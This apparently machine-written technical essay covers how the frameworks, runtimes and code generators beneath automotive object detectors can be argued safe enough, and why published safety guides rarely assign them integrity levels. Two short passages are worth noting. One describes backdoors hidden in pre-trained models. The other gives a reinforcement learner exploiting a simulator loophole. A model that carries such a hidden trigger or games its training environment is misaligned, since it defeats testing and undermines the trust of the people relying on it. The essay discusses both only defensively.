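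## How can a framework that was not built for safety be argued to be good enough?

In the 2022 edition of its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, the Safety-Critical Systems Club sets two objectives for the software beneath a learned component. COM4-1 is that the software is "developed and maintained using appropriate standards", and COM4-2 is that software misbehaviour does not result in incorrect outputs. Users of the next edition, V4 (2024), are expected to explain and justify what they take words such as "appropriate" to mean.

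The Club explains COM4-2 as requiring the system to detect misbehaviour and respond to it. This is less strict than the literal reading, which would mean that no software fault could produce a wrong bounding box.

A framework such as PyTorch does not meet COM4-1, because its developers did not follow a safety standard. The Club then expects a justification of why each supporting library is suitable. It suggests gathering extra evidence about the functions in use, comparing independently developed libraries, or rewriting the chosen algorithm from scratch. A carmaker can also buy certified software, cite a record of past use, or add a monitor so that less depends on the framework.

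Safety engineers usually handle software of uncertain pedigree by running it in a protected environment and checking everything that goes in and comes out. The Club considers this inappropriate for machine-learning libraries because they are too pervasive. A map display can crash in a protected environment without affecting the brakes, but a framework carries out nearly every step between the camera image and the bounding boxes.

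This objection is strongest for a complete framework. A small inference runtime can run as a separate program that takes in pixels and outputs bounding boxes, and the operating system can stop it from overwriting other programs' memory. This keeps a crash from spreading, but a wrong answer can still reach the other programs, because only a component that can itself find pedestrians could detect that one is missing from the output.

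COM4-1 also covers pre-trained models, which many teams use as a starting point. Such a model can contain a backdoor that makes it misbehave in very specific circumstances, and ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger it. The Club therefore wants developers to get these models from trusted sources, over a channel that guarantees nobody has altered them. Evidence about the library doesn't address this risk, because a library that works correctly will still run a tampered model.

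### Extra evidence for the functions in use

A detector uses only a small part of a framework. Engineers can take the list of operations from the ISO/PAS 8926 impact analysis, check it against known bugs and test each operation. They then claim only that these operations work in this network, which is far narrower than claiming that PyTorch is correct.

To judge such a test, they need a limit that separates rounding from a fault. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of sums of products, and numerical analysis provides a limit for those. For n products in 32-bit floating point,

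|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ about n × 2⁻²⁴ × (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|).

This holds for any order of addition, as long as no number is too large or too small for the format. For a layer that combines a 3 by 3 window from 128 channels, n is 1,152. If the sizes of the products add up to 50, rounding can change the result by at most 0.0034. An error of 0.01 must therefore come from either a fault or a setting that the engineers didn't know about, such as lower precision.

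Real rounding errors are usually much smaller than the limit, so a minor fault can go undetected. Some libraries also use faster formulas for these layers that round less accurately, so the engineers would have to switch those off or accept a wider limit.

The harder problem is that a library's functions are not independent, because they share a memory manager, a compiler and a scheduler. No test of a single operation would catch the PyTorch bug that kept a model's old weights in use after a program had loaded new ones. Testing therefore also needs to include long runs of the whole network on the car's own computer, with the other programs active.

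### Comparing independent libraries

Engineers can also use differential testing as evidence, by running the detector with the same weights and images in two libraries. If the results agree apart from rounding, a fault in only one of the libraries can't have affected them, at least for those images.

Libraries from separate projects can still depend on the same code. On an NVIDIA graphics processor, for example, PyTorch and TensorFlow both normally pass their heaviest calculations to NVIDIA's cuDNN library, so a fault in cuDNN would produce the same wrong answer in both.

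In their helicopter tests, Valot and colleagues turned the load model into C with two code generators, onnx2c and ACETONE, and compared both versions with the original trained Keras model. This comparison also covered the export to ONNX. Comparing the two C versions only with each other would have missed an error in the exported ONNX file, because both generators read that file.

A slow, simple program often makes a better reference than a second large library. A convolution, the main operation in an image detector, takes six nested loops for one image. A programmer can write it in 64-bit arithmetic without any machine-learning library and run it on an ordinary processor. It would be far too slow for use in a car, but tests can run overnight. The programmer should work from the written definition of each operation rather than from the library's code, to avoid copying its mistakes. But if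 the definition is unclear about, for example, how to pad the edges of an image, the programmer and the library's developers can misread it in the same way.

### Code small enough to certify

The Club's third suggestion is to use a library for experiments and then reimplement only the algorithm that the developers choose. A code generator can produce much of the new code. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes one that turns a trained network into plain C, with the weights written in as constants. The generated code needs no library except the standard mathematical functions.

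*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a generator designed for safety-critical systems. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023), a set of slides from ANITI, a research institute in Toulouse, lists two DO-178C requirements that it targets: traceable code and a tight limit on running time.

ACETONE generates a separate piece of C code for each layer from a template, in a fixed order and with memory reserved in advance. A reviewer can follow each layer from the description to the code. This supports the claim that every part of the program implements a stated part of the network, which nobody could claim about a general framework. Short loops with fixed limits are also the most practical kind of code to prove correct. If the carmaker retrains the network without changing its layers, only the numbers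 change, and the reviewers don't have to start again.

Engineers calculate the longest running time with OTAWA, a tool that works from the compiled program and a model of the processor. According to the Club, this may be no harder for a neural network than for conventional software, because a network applies the same calculations to every input. Post-processing, however, takes longer for a crowded street than for an empty one, because it compares candidate boxes in pairs. Comparing 100 boxes takes 4,950 comparisons, and comparing 1,000 takes 499,500. The programmers have to cap the number of boxes before they can state a time limit.

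Generated code can be fast. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* reports that its C code cut the longest measured running time by 62% on average compared with TensorFlow Lite, a runtime for small devices. But the comparison doesn't include large detectors on graphics processors, where speed becomes the main difficulty.

Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, explain that aviation is moving from single-core to multi-core processors and is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. They extended ACETONE so that several cores can share the work. Before generating the code, the tool assigns layers to cores in a fixed schedule. For each pair of cores and each direction, it adds one shared array for data and one flag that shows which core's turn it is. Four cores need 24 extra variables,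 few enough for people to review, but 20 cores would need 760.

Their example is an image classifier based on the GoogleNet network:

| | One core, cycles | Four cores, cycles | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, calculated limit | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Part that can run in parallel, calculated limit | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Part that can run in parallel, measured | 272 million | 186 million | 31% |

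The overall saving is small because two early layers account for 83% of the calculated total, and all four cores repeat them. Splitting those layers might help, but ACETONE's users have to make any changes to the network's structure themselves. The parallel part saved less on the real processor than calculated, partly because a core cannot write new data until another core has read the old data.

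The calculated limits are for a different chip from the one measured, because OTAWA didn't support the target. They show how much time the extra cores save, but an engineer couldn't use them as a time limit for the product. Measurements alone wouldn't be enough either, because one step took far longer in one of ten runs than in the other nine, and someone who had stopped after five runs could easily have missed it.

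These times are too long for the emergency brake. At a billion cycles a second, the parallel part alone would take about 0.19 seconds, while the camera delivers an image every 0.1 seconds. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recommend multi-core processors for small and medium-sized networks. A carmaker would have to choose a smaller detector, process fewer images a second, or go back to a graphics processor and its large libraries. A smaller detector may miss more pedestrians, so code that is easier to certify can make the car less safe.

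Generators also support only some kinds of layer, and they could introduce errors into the product. Somebody either qualifies the generator as a tool or reviews the C code and tests it against the trained model.

### Certified runtimes and operating systems

A carmaker that needs a graphics processor can buy software for it that an independent assessor has already certified to ISO 26262. The assessor examines the supplier's process and evidence, then issues a certificate for a particular product. The carmaker can cite this certificate in place of development records that it could never have produced itself. The certificate's detailed terms determine whether it covers the detector.

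NVIDIA (2025) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified DriveOS 6.0, the software platform for NVIDIA's in-car computers, to ASIL D. NVIDIA's 2025 slides on Linux use the phrase "up to ASIL D", so some components may have lower levels. An engineer would have to check the certificate and its safety manual for the inference runtime's level.

The scope is clearer for an earlier version, DriveOS 5.2. Burke's *Safe Travels*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, gives its level as ASIL B, and NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future* states that it includes TensorRT and the CUDA libraries, which run calculations on the graphics processor. This version's certificate may be the one TR 5469 alludes to when it calls TensorRT certified.

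TensorRT comes in several forms, and they don't all have the same status:

| Component | Status in NVIDIA's documents |
|---|---|
| DriveOS 5.2, including CUDA libraries and TensorRT | Certified to ASIL B |
| DriveOS 6.0 | Certified to ASIL D, or "up to" ASIL D |
| TensorRT 10.10 package for DriveOS Linux, with the builder, file readers and standard runtime | "Non-Safety Related" |
| TensorRT safety package for the QNX operating system | Separate package, without some ready-made routines |
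| TensorRT 11 safety runtime | Available only on DriveOS 7 |

NVIDIA uses the "Non-Safety Related" label for a package that includes the builder, the program that converts a trained network into one the chip can run. If developers do all their work with this package, a certificate they cite for DriveOS is evidence for a different product.

The safety version can also run the network differently. NVIDIA (2026) excludes the CUTLASS static kernels, a group of ready-made routines, from the safety package for QNX. A network may therefore use different arithmetic code in the car than on the developers' computers, and round differently. An older release of NVIDIA's software did not yet support a general matrix-multiplication layer for safety use. A carmaker whose detector needed one would have had to change the network or wait.

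According to NVIDIA's *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x*, developers can no longer restrict a standard build to the operations that the safety runtime supports, as they could in an earlier version. A successful standard build therefore doesn't show that the safety runtime will accept the network. NVIDIA recommends starting with a proxy that stands in for the safety runtime. Tests on the proxy are useful early on, but engineers have to repeat them on the safety runtime itself.

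The same guide describes a tool that checks kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor. It also refers to a safety manual that covers the inference software as a "safety element out of context" (SEooC). The supplier of an SEooC develops it without knowing which car it will go into, and so has to make assumptions about the car, for instance that something outside the runtime detects when an answer is late. If the carmaker's design doesn't meet an assumption, the certificate doesn't support the claim.

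The runtime itself provides some of the protection. NVIDIA's *TensorRT 10.4.0* lists errors that the safety interface can report while the network runs, including infinite values, results that are not a number, and attempts to read or write outside a table. These checks would catch a calculation that overflows, but not swapped colour channels or a wrong formula for the boxes, because those errors produce ordinary numbers.

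Certification doesn't remove every fault. In TensorRT 8.6.13, NVIDIA fixed a bug in the safety runtime, which had failed to select a required mode at startup. NVIDIA counts 7 million lines of safety-assessed code on its platform. If one fault remained in every 10,000 lines, the platform would contain 700, though most would have no effect on any one car.

The hardware has its own rating. NVIDIA's 2023 assessment gives the Orin chip ASIL D for systematic faults but ASIL B for random ones. In the example, the goal of avoiding needless braking has ASIL C. The carmaker would have to show that the radar, on separate hardware, makes up for the chip's lower rating for random faults, or add its own measures against those faults.

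Carmakers can also buy a safety-certified operating system, but many developers prefer Linux. The NVIDIA slides describe an approach to qualifying Linux for ASIL B, and a project called ELISA works on safety measures for the Linux kernel. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) think such software can in principle be assured by inspecting its code, however complex it is, because it works as its programmers designed it. They don't think this is true of a trained network.

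### Records of past use

PyTorch has had millions of users for years, which could be offered as evidence that it is good enough. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and the machinery standard ISO 13849 all have rules for software that is "proven in use". Morikawa and Matsubara compare five safety concepts for learned components, and proven in use is the only one they say supports confidence in both the development process and the output.

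The argument is that the same software has run for a long time under the same conditions, that people would have noticed failures, and that there were very few. Each part is doubtful for PyTorch. Its users run many versions on many kinds of computer, mostly in offices and data centres. Nobody records how many hours each version has run, and many silent faults go unreported.

A carmaker's own fleet gives better evidence, because the carmaker knows the version and the computer it runs on. Schildbach gives an ASIL C limit of 10 incidents in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that limit, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would need more than eight years without an incident.

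Even such a record can understate the failure rate. If drivers report one failure in ten, 10 reported incidents in a billion hours mean there were actually 100. The share reported could be much lower for the emergency brake, because a driver who sees a pedestrian and brakes in time never learns that the detector missed the person. Drivers do notice when the car brakes for no reason, so the record is far better evidence about ghost braking than about missed pedestrians.

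The carmaker can repair part of this weakness by looking for failures instead of waiting for complaints. Cars can store a random sample of raw images with the boxes that the runtime produced, and engineers can run the same images through a reference program. Every difference between the two outputs counts as an incident, whether or not anyone noticed it on the road. But if the cars store only images in which the runtime produced boxes, the sample will exclude the failures that matter most, those in which the runtime missed every object.

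Past use is most convincing as evidence for small, stable software that does the same job everywhere it is used, such as a camera driver that has not changed for several product models. An inference runtime that gets a new version every few months never builds up a comparable record.

### Monitors that lower the required level

The carmaker can also design the system so that a fault in the framework matters less. The Club notes that monitors may reduce how critical a computation is. Under the functional-safety standards, Morikawa and Matsubara explain, the monitor takes over the integrity level of the learned component, which engineers can then treat as QM. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide a template for a safety argument for this design.

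Morikawa and Matsubara require the monitor to be sufficiently independent of the component. Engineers must look for common causes that could disable both, and for cascades, in which the failure of one causes the other to fail.

A monitor against ghost braking can be simple. The height of a person in the picture, in pixels, is roughly

focal length × real height / distance,

with the focal length of the camera also in pixels. If it is 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels high at 20 metres. The monitor takes the distance from the radar and rejects a box that is 300 pixels high. This takes a few lines of code and one division, with no graphics processor, and a programmer can develop it to ASIL C in the ordinary way.

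In the runway detector that Durand and colleagues describe, a health monitor runs similar checks. It tests whether the network's confidence is high enough, whether the corners of the runway fit together geometrically, whether the runway is the expected one, and whether the estimated position has suddenly jumped. The aircraft also compares the camera's result with satellite navigation and a radio landing system, which don't depend on the image.

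A simple monitor can detect late outputs and repeated images, and it can run the built-in test with a stored image. Detecting a missed pedestrian is harder, because the monitor would need its own way of detecting people.

The monitor's response also has to be safe. If an input fails, the Club suggests using the last good value, a constant safe value, or a value from another subsystem, or marking the output as incorrect. At 70 km/h, a car that reuses the boxes from the previous image travels nearly 2 metres on old data, which may be tolerable once but not for a whole second. After that, the emergency brake can switch itself off and warn the driver. A car without a driver would have to slow down or stop.

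### When the monitor shares the framework's libraries

If the monitor is a second network on the same graphics processor as the detector, both may call the same driver and numerical libraries. A fault in that shared software could affect both at once.

Suppose the detector's software produces a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and an independent monitor overlooks 1 in 1,000 of them. The car then brakes for nothing once in a million hours. Now suppose 1% of the false alarms come from a shared library that also disables the monitor. The rate becomes

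0.001 × (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01) = 0.000011 per hour,

or about once in 91,000 hours. The small shared part causes more than nine tenths of the remaining risk, and a better monitor would hardly change the result.

The usual reply is to run the monitor on a separate processor and keep its code simple. The height check meets both conditions. It shares no graphics driver, numerical library or neural-network compiler with the detector, so the carmaker can treat much of that software as QM for ghost braking.

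The reply is weaker for missed pedestrians, because a monitor that can find people in an image is itself a detector and will probably need a graphics processor and a large library again. Using a chip and libraries from another manufacturer would remove much of the risk of common-cause failure, but would be expensive. A sensor that measures obstacles directly would need less software, but would bring back needless stops for cardboard boxes.

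Separate processors can also share an input. If the camera driver keeps delivering the same image, the boxes will still have a plausible height for a while. The camera should therefore number and timestamp each image so that the monitor can reject a repeat without examining the pixels.

Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more different learned components instead of a monitor. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe, and they believe the same could apply to wrong outputs from independent components. They want the components to use different inputs, or different models, data and development teams. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that such independence is doubtful for software. Morikawa and Matsubara concede that each component may still need safety measures at the original level, so unless the carmaker uses ASIL decomposition,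 it could pay for three components without lowering the level of any of them.

### What a partition can protect

Sometimes the monitor and the detector have to share a computer. The argument then also relies on partitioning, which means that the operating system gives each program its own memory and its own share of processor time. For example, it could reserve 10 milliseconds of every tenth of a second for the monitor. The claim is that a fault in the detector's software can't stop the monitor from working. The evidence is the operating system's certificate and tests in which engineers deliberately make the detector crash, hang or request too much memory.

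Programs with separate memory areas can still delay one another. When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues ran their classifier on four cores, reading the input took much longer than on one, because the cores interfered with each other. The team left a precise study of this interference out of scope and added a margin to the calculated times to account for it. On a shared computer, the engineers would have to measure the monitor's response time while the detector and every other program use the memory as heavily as they can.

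A partition protects the monitor and the radar routine from the framework, but it doesn't lower the level required of the framework. To lower that level, the carmaker still needs a monitor that can catch wrong boxes.

### Choosing a route for each layer

These routes can be combined, and different layers of the emergency brake need different routes. The table assumes that a large detector runs on a graphics processor and that the car's driver can still brake.

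| Layer | Main route | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | Past use and a monitor | Fleet records; image numbers and times | Wrong pixels that look normal |
| Image decoding and scaling | Reimplementation | Code review; pixel-by-pixel comparison with the developers' software | An error in the shared specification |
| Inference runtime and numerical libraries | Certified product, with extra tests of the operations in use | Certificate and safety manual; comparison with a simple reference program | Rare values and states that no test reached |
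| Graphics driver | Certified product | Certificate for the exact version | Assumptions that the car doesn't meet |
| Operating system | Certified product with partitions | Certificate; timing tests under full load | Interference through shared memory |
| Post-processing | Reimplementation | Requirements, code review and tests at the required ASIL | A wrong threshold in the requirements |
| Converter and compiler | Comparison of outputs | Trained and deployed models run on the same raw images | Images outside the comparison |
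| Training framework | Independent test of the finished model | Test results; comparison of single training steps | Rare groups of pedestrians |
| Test scripts | Reimplementation by a second programmer | Matching scores; invented cases with known answers | The same misunderstanding in both scripts |

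## Why do published safety cases and guides rarely say how good this software must be?

An engineer who has chosen a route for each layer still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and would naturally look to published guides and safety cases for an answer. Those discussed here all mention some supporting software, and most call for evidence about it, but only one assigns that software a level, and only as an illustration.

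### What the guides ask for

AMLAS divides the safety work on a machine-learning component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a template for part of the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the first version in 2021, and the same group later wrote a journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025).

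In the learning stage, developers argue that the model type, parameters and development process they chose are suitable. Their development log is the evidence for all three claims. In the journal version's example, a team building a road-sign detector picks YOLO because it has worked in similar applications, and starts from the weights of a network made for a self-driving truck. The team could add a check of the training framework under the claim about the process, but the template doesn't require one.

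Paterson and colleagues are more specific about the deployment stage. They want developers to write down what they assume about the product's hardware, sensors and software libraries, and they name TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile as libraries that may differ from those used in development. The developers then check whether the real platform matches these assumptions. If the platform has a newer version of a library, they need enough verification to show that it is compatible with the old one. In the example, the team trains in TensorFlow and deploys in TensorFlow Lite. Because TensorFlow Lite stores the weights less precisely, the team repeats the verification tests on the product's hardware.

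This sets a pass mark for the runtime but doesn't assign it a level. The detector in the example needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. TensorFlow Lite is good enough if it lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.91, but not if it lowers it to 0.89. But the test can only reveal faults that the test images trigger. The claim about the platform also covers only differences from what the developers assumed, so if they assumed a faulty library and the product uses the same one, there is no difference to justify.

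*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The vehicle learns in a simulator. The paper treats the simulator as a tool for generating data, so the simulator must reproduce real motion accurately and cover the environment in which the vehicle will work.

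Those demands concern the simulator's realism, but its code matters at least as much. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that reinforcement learning can exploit loopholes in its training environment. If the simulator failed to register collisions at one corner of the obstacle, the vehicle could learn to pass through that corner.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, also leaves the threshold to developers. It lists what a safety case has to address but doesn't set pass/fail criteria for safety.

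| Work | Supporting software it names | What it asks for or reports | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, AMLAS | Development tools and test platform | Reasons for choosing the tools; a claim that the test platform is representative | None |
| Paterson and colleagues, AMLAS journal version | TensorFlow Lite, PyTorch Mobile | Comparison with the assumed platform; repeated tests on the product's hardware | None in the learning and deployment stages |
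| Borg and colleagues, SMIRK | PyTorch, YOLOv5, Alibi Detect, a simulator | Tests of the finished model and the complete brake system | None among the requirements |
| Imrie and colleagues | Simulator | Realistic motion and coverage of the environment | None among the requirements |
| Safety-Critical Systems Club | Machine-learning libraries and tool kits | Appropriate standards; detection of software misbehaviour | DO-178C Level D or A, as an illustration |

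### What the SMIRK safety case assures

SMIRK is the fullest public example. Borg and colleagues published the code, the data and the 34 documents that AMLAS calls for. They held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and the other of the data specification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had set aside.

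The table shows the results for the network alone and for the network combined with the check that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (fail) | 0.015% |
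| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team also ran the complete system in the simulator. It braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes that stood in for harmless objects. The detector's slowest response took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

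These are good results for a narrow task. The simulated road has clear daytime weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### What SMIRK takes for granted

The check for unfamiliar images uses Alibi Detect, an open-source library from the company Seldon. The table shows that the detector gives twice as many false alarms as its requirement allows without the check, and that adding the check raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. A fault in this library could therefore make the system fail either of its two main safety requirements.

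The network is an unmodified YOLOv5, trained in PyTorch with the default settings for its main functions. The sections of the paper that specify and test the component give no evidence of how carefully PyTorch, YOLOv5 or Alibi Detect were developed. The team did test SMIRK's own Python classes with unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

The team's tests did run the libraries with the model, so they would have revealed any fault that caused many misses in the simulated scenes. They are much weaker evidence about faults that appear only after hours of driving, with unusual pixel values or alongside a competing program.

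SMIRK also relies heavily on its simulator, which supplies the training images, the labels and the final test. Borg and colleagues treat the labels as accurate because they come from the simulator's record, though they inspected a sample. In earlier work, they found that very similar scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators. Their labelling script can also make small errors. In one image, a stray pixel below a pedestrian's arm probably made the labelled box much too large, and the test counted the network's tighter box as an error.

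The scoring has inconsistencies too. The reported 94.4% is the number of pedestrians found divided by the number of all images, including those with no pedestrian. Counting only images with a pedestrian gives 98.0%. Dividing by all images also lowers the reported miss rate, from 3.4% to 3.2%. The paper defines a miss as an image in which the network returns no box at all. But the hits and misses in its results add up to 202,712, the number of images with a pedestrian, so the script must also have counted badly placed boxes as misses.

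Only the discrepancy in the last row of the table changes a verdict. The written requirement allows up to 1% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss, but the results table allows 3%. With the check switched on, 2.3% of the sequences failed, which meets the table's limit but not the requirement's. The braking is simulated, so the error endangers nobody, but a second calculation of the scores, made directly from the requirements, would probably have exposed all these discrepancies.

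### The Club's two levels

The only explicit level comes from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's 2022 guidance. Its chapter on tailoring explains how to adapt the work to the harm a failure could cause. The Club considers the familiar SILs and DALs suitable for describing how critical a learned component is. It wants developers to assign a level to each computation, each subsystem and the whole product, and to justify how the levels relate.

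Some standards exempt less critical software from certain objectives. The Club keeps all its objectives at every level and varies the effort and the amount of evidence. Developers who leave out a technique that could plausibly have increased confidence should record this and explain why, and for a highly critical system the explanation has to be very strong. An independent reviewer could use such a record to judge a team that runs PyTorch, even without a fixed threshold.

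An appendix illustrates the scheme with two example levels. "Basic", the likely minimum in practically every case, suits a computation of little consequence, such as one with a high-integrity monitor. "Very High" is a plausible maximum.

| Subject | Basic | Very High, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the supporting software | DO-178C Level D or similar | Level A or similar, instead of Level D |
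| Software misbehaviour | Stored inputs and expected outputs for a built-in test | Checks in the code, for example for numbers that are too large |
| Software that prepares data | Documentation and protection against accidental changes | Written requirements, and evidence that the software meets them |
| Test environment | Verification | Validation, version control and protection against unauthorised changes |

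The two levels are far apart, since DO-178C has 26 objectives for Level D and 71 for Level A. The Club says users can add levels in between, but doesn't say where a product such as an emergency brake would belong. A carmaker with a simple, independent height check might argue for a level close to Basic for ghost braking, but the check doesn't help with missed pedestrians, so the same software would need a higher level for those.

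PyTorch cannot meet even the Basic level, because its developers did not follow DO-178C at any level. A carmaker therefore can't use the table to decide whether extra tests of PyTorch would adequately substitute for Level D. The row on data preparation is also rather lenient. At the Basic level, a script that writes the labels for the test images would need no written requirements, although a fault in it could invalidate the whole test.

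The Club put the illustration in an appendix because it is less confident in the illustration than in the objectives. It also acknowledges that the objectives rest more on theory than on practical experience.

### What literature reviews cover

A review of certification research led by Florian Tambon (2022) sorted 217 studies into five categories: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification and safe reinforcement learning. Supporting software was not a category, even though Tambon knew the subject from leading the study of silent bugs in Keras.

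Two earlier reviews that Borg and colleagues summarise have the same gap. Mohseni and colleagues (2020) grouped safety techniques into inherently safe design, greater robustness and run-time error detection. Schwalbe and Schels (2020) organised theirs by development phase, from requirements to validation.

The lack of a category for this software is only weak evidence that the individual studies ignore it. Some of the 217 studies may discuss an inference runtime under verification, and run-time error detection can catch some software faults. But a researcher who used these reviews to learn what the field covers would find nothing pointing to compilers or data pipelines.

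### Does the level follow from existing standards?

Some guides explain why they leave the subject out. The Safety-Critical Systems Club deliberately concentrates its guide on autonomy and machine learning. It assumes that developers will apply general standards to everything else, and it wants to avoid duplicating them. The abstract of the guide's 2024 edition repeats this. Paterson and colleagues likewise leave out integration work that any safety-related component needs, including system tests and safety assessment.

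This is the best-supported explanation, and for software in the car it is also a reasonable division of labour. ISO 26262 assigns an ASIL to the inference runtime once engineers have rated the hazards, so a machine-learning guide would add nothing by repeating the procedure.

Paterson and colleagues advise developers to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, but this handover can fail. Their example for the car industry is ISO 21448, which doesn't cover malfunctions. A developer who combined only these two documents would find no integrity level to cover runtime malfunctions, because that level comes from ISO 26262.

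SMIRK is a similar case. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of each hazard and the driver's ability to control it, but their account of the hazards includes neither the third rating, exposure, nor an ASIL. With exposure ratings, they could have calculated an ASIL for the camera software, the runtime and the post-processing code.

Existing standards also cover only part of the problem. An automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) doesn't limit how far the deployed model may differ from the tested one, and it doesn't supply the development records that a framework lacks. A guide can therefore correctly refer to a level defined in another standard and still leave the engineer without a way to show that PyTorch meets it.

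The Club's second reason is that its guidance has to work in many industries, so it uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable". A single level would be wrong for most readers, since the same library might sort holiday photos in one product and find pedestrians in another. But even if a guide can't name one level for everyone, it could still explain how to derive a level from the hazard, or work through an example for a particular product, as the Club's appendix begins to do.

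### Other explanations

Model errors may attract more attention than faults in the software beneath the model. The categories in the reviews fit this explanation, and so does academic work on testing, which concentrates on the model, according to Borg and colleagues. Paterson and colleagues end with open questions about metrics, data and monitoring, but none about the software beneath the model. A team with thousands of missed pedestrians in its test results would also, understandably, work on those first.

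The published work doesn't show why researchers leave out supporting software. They may think it matters little, consider it a solved problem, or find papers on old problems harder to publish.

Confidentiality may be another reason. Borg and colleagues, who developed SMIRK, found their industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, they removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what and added disclaimers. They warn that legal discussions can completely stall such projects.

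This is direct evidence of why few companies publish safety cases, but it doesn't show what the unpublished ones contain. They may well include an ASIL for every program in the car, since ISO 26262 calls for one, but they may also treat a framework as vaguely as the public examples do. Confidentiality can't explain why the guides rarely say how good the software must be, because anyone can read them.

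A safety case for a prototype has less need to say how good the software must be, because nobody has to certify the prototype. Borg and colleagues chose Python for its machine-learning libraries and say that it isn't ideal for safety-critical software. They would expect a real car to use another language, such as C written to the MISRA rules, which exclude many error-prone habits. Imrie and colleagues also use a simulated vehicle. This explanation is convincing for these two works, but it doesn't extend to AMLAS as a whole, since Paterson and colleagues report its use for a prostate cancer system that is in clinical trials and clinical use.

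The remaining explanation is that frameworks change faster than anyone can assess them. New versions invalidate old evidence, and AMLAS therefore requires proof that a newer library is compatible. USCAR, a research organisation of American carmakers, observes that developers typically use open-source libraries, and concludes that deployment requires standardised ones "proven in practice". Frequent new versions make that difficult to achieve.

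But rapid change in the software is a poor reason for not setting a level, because the required level depends on the hazard, and a missed pedestrian is equally dangerous with every version of PyTorch. Rapid change does make it harder to show that a particular version meets the level. None of the works in the table gives rapid change as a reason for leaving the level out, so we can only guess whether it influenced them.

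### Counterexamples in aviation

Aviation engineers state a level far more often. Dmitriev and colleagues chose Level D for one airborne system, including its drivers and operating system, and aimed for Level C for their runway sign classifier. ED-324 will cover software up to Level C.

Aviation can do this partly because EASA and the company Daedalean began by examining how far DO-178C and other existing guidance apply to neural networks. Software levels were therefore part of the discussion from the start, whereas the Club and AMLAS took the general standards as given. The joint project produced a report in March 2020, and a follow-up project ran from July 2020 to May 2021.

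Aviation teams also tend to avoid the hardest case by writing or generating the network's code instead of running a general framework on the aircraft. Level C is much easier to assign to a few thousand lines of new code than to a large existing framework. Aviation's current tool rules don't clearly cover the programs on the ground that manage training data and train the model.
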